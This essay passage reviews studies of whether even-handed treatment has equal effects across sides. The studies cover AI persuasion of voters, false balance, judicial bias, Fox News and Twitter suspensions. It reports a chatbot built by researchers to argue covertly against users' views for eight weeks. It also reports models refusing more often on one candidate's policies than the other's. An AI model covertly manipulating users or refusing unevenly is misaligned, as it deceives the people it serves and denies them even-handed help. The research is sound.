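In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text conversations. Some of the people were elite competitive debaters, and the researchers later coached them using the AI that had beaten them. After coaching, the debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5). This gain was not statistically significant, but that does not show that coaching had no effect,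 since the data are also consistent with a gain of 2 points.

In another comparison, the researchers limited the AI to human writing speeds and message lengths. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with an interval for the difference from −1.7 to +1.6 points. This is good evidence that they were nearly equal, and it would support calling them equal for practical purposes if the margin had been set beforehand at 2 points, but not at 1.

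No formula gives the right margin, because a 1-point difference is trivial in an election won by 20 points but decisive in one won by half a point.

### One comment from each side

Research on false balance provides the clearest experimental evidence that treating two sides alike can affect them unequally. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed about 400 Americans the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed with a policy statement, disagreed with it or were uncertain. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

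The economists nearly all agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93 per cent accepted that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. They were divided on the other two, which were about the minimum wage and the effect of automation on pay. When the economists largely agreed, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

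Giving each side one comment therefore hurt the side with nearly all the experts but had little effect on the evenly matched dispute. Participants could see the correct figures throughout, so a broadcaster can't assume that mentioning the consensus once will cancel the effect of a two-person debate.

Koehler got similar results with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score out of 100. Those who also had to read and rate the most positive and most negative reviews estimated 84 on average for good films, compared with 89 for people who saw only the counts. Both groups estimated about 54 for mediocre films. The effect was smaller in two other versions that did not force people to pay attention to the reviews.

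The order of the comments may also matter. People gave more support to basing policy on the economists' views when the economist who agreed came first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the economist who disagreed came first (2.87). Koehler found no order effect on the measures of perceived agreement, so this result could be a fluke, but it is still a good reason for testers to vary the order.

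These effects were modest, and they were on people's estimates of what experts believed, not on their own beliefs. Koehler also chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on a more political subject, climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference.

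One remedy that helped was a statement stressing the broad agreement among experts. People gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading it, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because a statement can reduce a distortion without removing it. Presentation may also matter. Koehler cites research on vaccines and autism in which figures about the consensus worked better alongside a photograph of scientists.

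Koehler suggests showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view, to test one explanation of the effect. This would also test due weight directly. On the carbon tax, about 19 of 20 comments would come from economists who agreed.

### Models that nobody told to persuade

In most experiments on AI and political opinion, researchers instruct a model to take a side. These experiments measure how well the model persuades people, so they provide only indirect evidence about outcome neutrality. The direct evidence comes from the few experiments in which the model had no such instruction.

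Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters for *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) while Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump that November. 695 of them exchanged five rounds of messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the two candidates' policies. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. Before and after these tasks, the voters divided 100 points between the candidates to show which way they leaned.

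| Initial position | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden supporters | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Among the people who talked to a model, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 percentage points in their earlier answers to 4.6 afterwards. The comparison with the 240 writers is better evidence of cause, and by that measure the models moved people towards Biden by between 1.5 and 2.3 points out of 100.

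The effect was not neutral between the candidates. Potter and colleagues point out that many Biden supporters had already given Biden all 100 points, so they could not move further towards him. But this ceiling doesn't explain why Biden supporters as a group did not move towards Trump, since they had 93 points that they could have shifted to him.

The models' conduct was uneven too. In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found that they declined to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 36 per cent of the time and those of Trump's policies 17 per cent of the time. Slanted answers may have produced the slanted effect among neutral voters, since Llama 3 favoured Biden most and moved those voters most, to 57 points. Among Trump supporters, though, Llama 3 had the smallest effect, less than 1 point, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least and moved them by more than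 3. Some Trump supporters complained about obvious bias and held to their position. An auditor who used only the slant of each model's answers to predict its effect on this group would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how current assistants behave. The design is still good, and it would be worth repeating with a model that scores 99 per cent on a paired-prompt test.

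In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal version of GPT-3.5, a conservative version or one meant to be neutral, without telling them that any version might be biased. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions in a standard political quiz. People used it to learn about obscure subjects, mostly by asking what each subject was.

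The neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on two policies that liberals usually favour, the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants) and zoning that allows blocks of flats. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no party line to follow on such little-known subjects. A conservative who learns that the Lacey Act carries criminal penalties may like it for that reason.

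This looks like neutral conduct whose effect helps one side, possibly just because people learned what the law does. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only about 50 people from each party and there were only two topics of this kind. Everyone also talked to some version of the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the neutral version from the effect of thinking about the question twice.

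The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model had no detectable effect on these two subjects, while the conservative one moved both parties strongly towards opposition. But the neutral model had itself moved people in the liberal direction, which left the liberal model little to add and made the conservative one look much more persuasive. Compared with people's opinions before the conversation, the liberal model did have an effect.

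A model whose effects balance out overall may not be neutral on individual issues. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate on average because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. Voters assigned to discuss an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's position. If a model pushes people left on housing and right on crime, its average effect may be zero, but it would still help the left in a referendum on housing.

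### Persuaders for either side

Experiments with persuaders can still test the narrower question of whether the same instruction works equally well for both sides. This would matter to a developer that sold the same service to two rival campaigns.

In one task, the biased models had effects of nearly equal size. Fisher and colleagues asked people to act as a mayor and divide spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, with advice from a model. Democrats advised by the conservative model moved 8.4 per cent of the budget out of education and welfare, while Republicans advised by the liberal model moved 8.4 per cent into them. Both figures are uncertain by several points, so the match does not prove that the effects were equal. Only about half of the people who had a biased model recognised its bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected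 them.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran a larger experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign and published it in *Nature* in December 2025. A model tried to persuade each participant to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The effect was stronger on people who had opposed the model's candidate. For example, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

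The models received the same instructions for both candidates, including to stick to facts, but their conduct differed. Across countries and models, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai think this may reflect imbalances in what the models "know". A right-leaning campaign that bought this service would therefore get a less reliable product than its rival, even if both models won over the same number of voters.

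In the largest test in ordinary use, the results depended on how openly the model argued. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

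Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the campaign may have had no effect on this yes-or-no question. A more sensitive index of three questions did show a small effect. The covert effect seems to have been small mainly because persuasive conversations were rare and brief. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the subject never came up for four in ten people in the covert group.

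Velez and colleagues also reported the results for each direction of persuasion. The effects below are in standard deviations of the index.

| | Arguing for basic income | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who met the subject in the covert group | 65% | 56% |
| Average number of such conversations | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Effect of eight covert weeks | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| Effect of one open conversation | 0.22 | 0.42 |

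The covert instruction was the same for both directions, but the chatbot slipped in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. It often began its arguments against the policy by conceding the policy's benefits. The covert version therefore helped supporters of basic income more, although chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 0.057 and 0.022.

In the open conversations, the advantage went the other way, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. A chatbot that always argues against the user's opinion passes the side-swap test, because it treats supporters and opponents alike. But if equal numbers of each had this conversation, average support for basic income would fall by about 0.10 standard deviations, because supporters moved 0.42 toward opposition while opponents moved only 0.22 toward support.

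Even an experiment of this size cannot show whether small effects are equal in both directions. The 1-point estimate, based on 2,566 people, had a standard error of 1.36 points. The standard error of the difference between the two directions would be at least twice that, about 2.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points.

All these experiments gave both sides the same kind of persuader. If only one side has such a persuader, the effects will be more unequal. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen and researched the 10 positions and could win cash prizes. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

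The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. If so, the same AI may give more help to the side with more published evidence to draw on. These experiments did not test that, because they compared persuaders rather than sides.

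### Agents that bargain for opposing sides

In a negotiation, each side may have its own AI agent, a model that acts for a client and makes offers without needing approval for each one. Each side's gain is easy to measure from the price.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes simulated sales in which models bargained on behalf of consumers and shops. Shops with a weaker agent earned 9.5 per cent less profit on average than when both agents were strong, and those using GPT-3.5 earned up to 14 per cent less. Consumers with a weaker agent paid about 2 per cent more.

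A weak agent can cost a shop and a consumer almost the same amount even when the shop's percentage loss is much larger, because the shop's loss is a percentage of its profit and the consumer's is a percentage of the price. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $80 and sells it for $100. Losing 9.5 per cent of its $20 profit costs the shop $1.90, and paying 2 per cent more costs the consumer $2.00.

Those losses came from unequal service, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that equal service can also favour one side. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, some families of models tended to reach deals that favoured the seller, some favoured the buyer, and some were close to neutral. These tendencies persisted whether or not delay made a deal less valuable to both sides, so they seem to come from the models rather than from that feature of the instructions. If a manufacturer and a retailer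 both used the same seller-favouring model, they would get identical service, but the manufacturer, as the seller, would probably get the better deal.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews early evidence that clients with less capable agents predictably lose. It discusses remedies including a basic agent for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. These would make the service more equal, but they wouldn't help a retailer whose agent was as capable as the manufacturer's and came from a model family that favours sellers.

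A tester can separate the two problems by running each negotiation twice, swapping the agents' roles the second time. Suppose two agents bargain over how to divide $100. Agent X gets $60 when it is the seller, and agent Y gets $56 when it is. The seller's average is $58, so being the seller is worth $8 over an equal split. As seller, X gets $2 more than that average and Y gets $2 less, so X is also slightly the stronger bargainer. Because the test requires no human participants, a developer could run thousands of these negotiations for about the price of a paired-prompt test.

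## Observed outcomes in courts, media and online platforms

Courts sometimes assign judges to lawsuits, and companies sometimes choose which towns get a new television channel, for reasons that have little to do with the outcomes researchers study. Researchers can't make these choices at random themselves, but in such cases they can compare outcomes almost as they would in an experiment.

Many courts assign cases to judges at random or in rotation. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so a lasting difference in results must come from the judges. Comparing judges this way fails if clerks steer certain cases to certain judges. It also fails if people who dislike their judge settle or give up, because the judges then decide different mixes of cases.

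Television channels usually reach some towns before others, so a researcher can compare how votes changed in towns that have a channel with how they changed in towns that don't have it yet. The comparison assumes that votes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the channel. Nobody can observe this directly, but it is more plausible if votes in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier elections.

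Online platforms keep records of what people do, so researchers can apply a rule to those records by computer and count how many people on each side it would penalise. If people would have behaved the same way under the rule, even-handed enforcement would have produced those counts.

### The same claim before different judges

In Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, cases were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. Shayo and Zussman (2011), in *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, found that judges favoured members of their own group. The bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the year before the ruling.

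Measuring this kind of bias takes two comparisons. Suppose Jewish judges accept 60 per cent of claims by Jewish plaintiffs and 50 per cent of claims by Arab plaintiffs. That 10-point gap might only mean the Jewish plaintiffs had stronger claims. But suppose Arab judges, who get the same mix of cases, accept 54 per cent of claims by Jewish plaintiffs and 56 per cent of claims by Arab plaintiffs, a gap of 2 points in the other direction. The strength of the claims can't explain the 12-point difference between the two gaps, so that difference must come from the judges.

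The calculation still doesn't show which judges are biased. If the Jewish plaintiffs' claims really were 10 points stronger, the Jewish judges were neutral and the Arab judges were not. If the claims were equally strong, the Jewish judges showed most of the bias. Random assignment shows that judges differ, but not what the correct decisions were. The link with terrorism helps a little, because it suggests that the judges were not simply applying two settled views of the law.

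Studies of whether judges favor their own ethnic or racial group have reached different results. *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making* reports that judges in Kenya were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant a criminal appeal by someone of their own ethnic group. *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias*, by Depew, Eren and Mocan, reports the opposite pattern in an American state's juvenile courts between 1996 and 2012. Black and white juveniles there were more likely to be locked up, and got longer sentences, when the judge was of their own race.

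An average can also hide large differences between judges. Yoresh and Zou, in *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, ranked judges in India's criminal courts by how much they favoured defendants of their own religion. Within the same court, a defendant who shared the judge's religion was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be acquitted by a judge at the 75th percentile than by one at the 25th, a difference equal to 45 per cent of the average acquittal rate. If some judges favour their own group and others are harsh towards it, the court may look neutral overall even though the treatment of each defendant depends on which judge hears the case.

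Recusal does little to prevent this kind of partiality, because a judge's ethnicity or religion is not normally a ground for recusal. Random assignment doesn't remove the bias either, but it prevents the parties from choosing a judge who suits them.

### How often a withdrawal ends in a tie

The Oklahoma charter school case ended in a tie after one justice withdrew, which is unusual. In *Recusals and the "Problem" of an Equally Divided Supreme Court*, Black and Epstein (2005) examined 6,815 cases that the US Supreme Court decided after oral argument in its 1946 to 2003 terms. Excluding absences due to illness and cases argued before a justice joined the Court, they found 599 cases in which a justice's withdrawal could have led to a tie. Only 49 of these, or 8 per cent, ended in a tie, while 236 were unanimous.

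A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place, so these ties denied a victory to at most 49 appealing parties in nearly sixty years. A tie decided the whole outcome for those parties, but the risk in any one case is fairly small.

Black and Epstein expected about 114 ties, given how often the Court was closely divided. That estimate is too high because it treats every close case with an absent justice as a tie. If a justice chosen at random leaves a 5–4 case, there is a five-in-nine chance that the vote becomes a 4–4 tie. Otherwise it becomes 5–3. This correction lowers the expected number of ties to about 63 and the shortfall from 65 to 14.

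Black and Epstein suggest that justices may be less willing to recuse themselves from cases they expect to be close, or may change their votes to avoid a tie. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in 1959 that he had joined a colleague's opinion, although he preferred to dismiss the case, because the Court would otherwise have split evenly. If justices with a conflict of interest stay on in close cases, ties are rare partly because those justices don't recuse themselves when one vote matters most. Nobody can test this properly because there is no record of when justices considered recusing themselves and decided not to.

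Justice Sandra Day O'Connor owned shares in several companies that came before the Court, so the law often required her to withdraw. Seven of her 41 recusals (17 per cent) led to ties, about twice the general rate. This is what one would expect if justices avoid withdrawing from close cases when they have a choice. But seven is a small number, and O'Connor was often in the majority in close cases, which would also make ties more likely when she was absent.

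As withdrawals became rarer, a larger share of them were followed by ties. Ties followed 11 of 75 withdrawals (15 per cent) while William Rehnquist was chief justice, and none under Fred Vinson in the 1940s and early 1950s. The overall figure of 8 per cent therefore probably understates the rate for the modern Court.

### Fox News, town by town

The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how 9,256 towns in 28 states voted in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. By November 2000, about a fifth of the towns had the channel.

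In the raw figures, Fox News appears to have hurt the Republicans. Their share of the two-party vote rose from 47.9 to 53.8 per cent in towns with the channel and from 46.7 to 53.8 per cent in towns without it, so the gain was 1.2 points smaller in towns with Fox News.

But these towns were also larger and more urban, and their cable systems averaged 44.5 channels, compared with 24.7 elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore compared towns within the same congressional district or county, adjusted for population and cable system, and gave more weight to towns with more voters. After these adjustments, towns with and without Fox News had voted similarly in 1996. Whether a town had the channel seems to have depended largely on accidents, such as when the local cable company signed a contract.

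In this comparison, Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes, which they thought was probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election. They found no such effect in elections before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox News had entered towns that were already moving right.

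The Republican share in Senate races rose by 0.7 points, although Fox News hardly covered most of those candidates. The channel therefore seems to have changed voters' general leanings, not just their opinion of George W. Bush. It also raised turnout, especially in more Democratic districts, so part of the Republican gain probably came from conservatives who would otherwise not have voted.

This is good evidence of an unequal effect, with some reservations. An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the result depends on the data and methods. Estimates of the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel persuaded also range from 3 to 28 per cent. This is partly because one measure of viewing counts anyone who remembers watching in the past week, while the other counts only people who watched for at least half an hour.

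The voting figures also can't show whether Fox News was slanted. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that their method works equally well if Fox News was in the political centre and the other networks were on the left. They relied on a separate study of its content for evidence that it was to the right of the other networks. The channel helped Republicans compared with the cable package without it, but to compare its effect with that of a balanced set of channels, we would need to know how balanced the old package was. RT made a similar point about British television, and the courts there avoided the problem by judging each broadcaster on its own programmes.

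### Public television in Canada and Norway

The same method would be more useful here if it were used to measure the effect of a broadcaster that has to be impartial. The closest estimates are for public broadcasters, which aren't necessarily bound by an impartiality rule like Ofcom's.

Canada introduced television in 1952, and until 1958 the government allowed only one station in each area, so viewers could watch either the publicly owned Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) or a private station. In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) used this policy to compare elections in 263 districts. They found no significant change in the Liberal or Conservative share of the vote after either kind of television arrived, although critics have long accused the CBC of leaning centre-left.

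Television reached districts near Toronto and Montreal early, and those districts may have differed politically from remote ones. To account for this, Bühler and Dickens simulated 500 other ways the network could have spread, with transmitters in the big markets still likely to come first. They averaged each district's signal strength across the simulations to get its expected signal, then used only the difference between its actual and expected signal, which they treated as chance. The method assumes that the simulated networks are realistic alternatives to the real one.

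The result is encouraging for public broadcasting but weak evidence of equal effects. With 263 districts instead of 9,256 towns, a shift as small as the one from Fox News would be hard to detect. The finding also covers only the first few years of television.

Turnout fell in districts with public television but not in those with private stations. The fall was 2.1 percentage points, according to a summary of the version published in 2026, *National Content, Local Consequences*. Bühler and Dickens attribute it to a lack of local news. In prime time, private stations showed 40 minutes of locally produced information for every hour of national information, while public stations showed 18. The difference in turnout is hard to attribute to entertainment, since both kinds of station broadcast about the same amount of it.

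When turnout falls, the larger party loses more votes than the smaller one, even if each party's share stays the same. As with the voting assistant, whether this counts as neutral depends on whether one compares vote shares or vote totals.

Television had a different effect in Norway, where the public service began in 1960 and, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), took the BBC as its model. Mountains and distance largely determined when each place could receive it. Sorensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, compared municipalities over four decades and found that television increased interest in politics and modestly raised turnout. Public ownership therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on turnout. The effect may depend more on what the programmes contain and what people would otherwise have read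 or heard. Turnout doesn't show which party gained, so the Norwegian result can't establish whether the service was neutral in effect.

### Suspensions on Twitter

Conservatives in the United States often accuse social media companies of unfairly enforcing their rules against misinformation. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Supporters of Donald Trump were 4.4 times as likely to have their accounts suspended as supporters of Joe Biden, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

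The Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. Mosleh and colleagues concluded that a politically neutral rule against such links would still have penalised them more often, and found similar patterns in other data covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* concludes that the larger number of sanctions against conservatives is not in itself evidence of bias.

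People disagree about what counts as misinformation, so a rule based on fact-checkers' ratings may already be biased if fact-checkers lean left, an objection that Reason anticipates in its commentary on the study. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from ordinary people, in groups balanced by party and in groups made up only of Republicans. The difference in sharing remained even with the Republican raters. This is a strong answer to the charge that liberal raters produced the result, but the ratings are a less complete measure of accuracy because the raters judged whole sites. A true article from a distrusted site would count against the person who shared it, and people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it.

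Later work used ratings of individual posts from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to other people's posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that this system also flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats'. The need for agreement makes it hard for one side to get its own notes published, but errors that nobody writes a note about still go unflagged. If Democrats spent more time than Republicans looking for the other side's errors, they would find more of them even if both sides made the same number.

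A rule can also turn a moderate difference in behaviour into a very large difference in penalties. Suppose users on one side share an average of two low-quality links a month and users on the other share four, with individual numbers varying at random. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent events.

| Rule | Suspended, average of two links | Suspended, average of four links | Ratio |
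|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend after three links | 32.3% | 76.2% | 2.4 |
| Suspend after eight links | 0.11% | 5.1% | 47 |

Both rules treat every user alike. The lenient rule suspends far fewer people. Its effect is much more unequal as a ratio, but the strict rule's effect is more unequal in percentage points, with a gap of 44 points instead of 5. A company could therefore choose a rule because it hits one side harder and still apply it consistently. Judging the company's aim requires knowing how it chose the threshold and whether it looked at the political results first.

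### What a feed amplifies

The order in which a platform shows posts also helps or hinders each side. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) used an experiment that Twitter had run on its users. The company kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first, while other users got a personalised feed. In six of seven countries, personalisation amplified posts by legislators from the mainstream right more than posts by those from the mainstream left.

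Because Twitter had chosen the groups at random, this is strong evidence that the personalised feed caused the unequal exposure, but it doesn't show why. The ranking system could have favoured the right directly, or applied one formula to posts that got different reactions. For example, a feed that promotes the posts with the most replies will favour a party whose posts provoke more arguments, even if the formula contains nothing about parties.

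The baseline, a feed that shows the newest posts first, is not neutral in effect either, because it favours people who post often. If one party posts 20 times a day and its rival posts 10 times, the first will take up about twice as much of the feed. Personalisation could then make the parties' total exposure more equal by amplifying the second party more. Greater exposure may also not win votes, since people may see a politician's post and dislike it.

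### Two explanations for the same gap

An unequal outcome may be evidence of bias, or it may be the expected result of applying one rule to people who behave differently. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users on each side, some of whom share many low-quality links while the rest share few. It suspends 29 users on side A and 86 on side B. The table shows two ways this could happen.

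| | Suspended among those who share few | Suspended among those who share many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 9 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 29 |
| Side B, if it behaves differently | 6 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 86 |
| Side B, if the platform treats it differently | 27 of 900 | 59 of 100 | 86 |

In the second row, the platform suspends 1 per cent of light sharers and 20 per cent of heavy sharers, the same rates as on side A. In the third row, side B behaves like side A, but the platform suspends side B's users about three times as often. An outsider who saw only the totals could not tell which of the two had happened.

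Platforms could help by releasing anonymised records of what each user shared and what penalty followed. The records would have to include users who broke the rules and got no penalty, because a list of suspensions can't show whether the platform was lenient towards one side. Appeals data would also be useful. If reviewers who don't know a user's politics overturn 30 per cent of suspensions on one side and 10 per cent on the other, the platform is probably suspending the first side on weaker evidence.

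Companies could also borrow a method from the courts and assign doubtful posts to moderators at random. As with the Israeli judges, this would show whether moderators differed in how they treated the two sides, but not whether they all shared a bias. To look for a shared bias, companies could use the side-swap test and give moderators matching posts with only the party changed.

Even complete records wouldn't show whether the rule itself is reasonable. If a platform defines low-quality news as anything from a list of sites that one party reads, it can enforce the definition consistently and still be unfair. The platform would need to justify its definition, as an employer does when defending a job requirement against a claim of disparate impact. It could, for instance, show that the definition identifies false or misleading material better than an alternative with a less unequal effect.

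### Deployed AI models

A deployed AI model can produce the same kind of gap. If it declines to write essays that depend on a false claim, and 10 per cent of one side's requests are for such essays, compared with 4 per cent of the other's, it will refuse the first side two and a half times as often. Paired prompts won't reveal this, because the tester writes equally reasonable requests for both sides. A developer could detect it in records of real requests by comparing how often the model refuses each side, both overall and on similar requests.

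Anthropic's data on real conversations from the 2026 midterms show how often people discussed politics and what kind of help they wanted. OpenAI has estimated from ChatGPT traffic how many answers show signs of bias. Neither set of figures measures whether one side gained more votes, support or practical help than the other.

A developer could better estimate a feature's effects by introducing it in stages. It might offer voting reminders in half of American counties, chosen at random, and in the rest only after the election. Many states publish records of who voted, and some include party registration, so researchers could compare turnout among registered Democrats and Republicans across the two groups of counties without reading any conversations. They would have to assume that the reminders had little effect on people in the counties that didn't yet have them.

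The effects would probably be small. If a tenth of each party's voters used the assistant, and it raised turnout among those users by 5 points for one party and 3 for the other, the parties' overall turnout would rise by 0.5 and 0.3 points. The 0.2-point difference is half the lowest estimate of the Fox News effect, and measuring that effect took data from more than nine thousand towns. The United States has only about three thousand counties, so the developer would do better to assign the feature by town or individual user.
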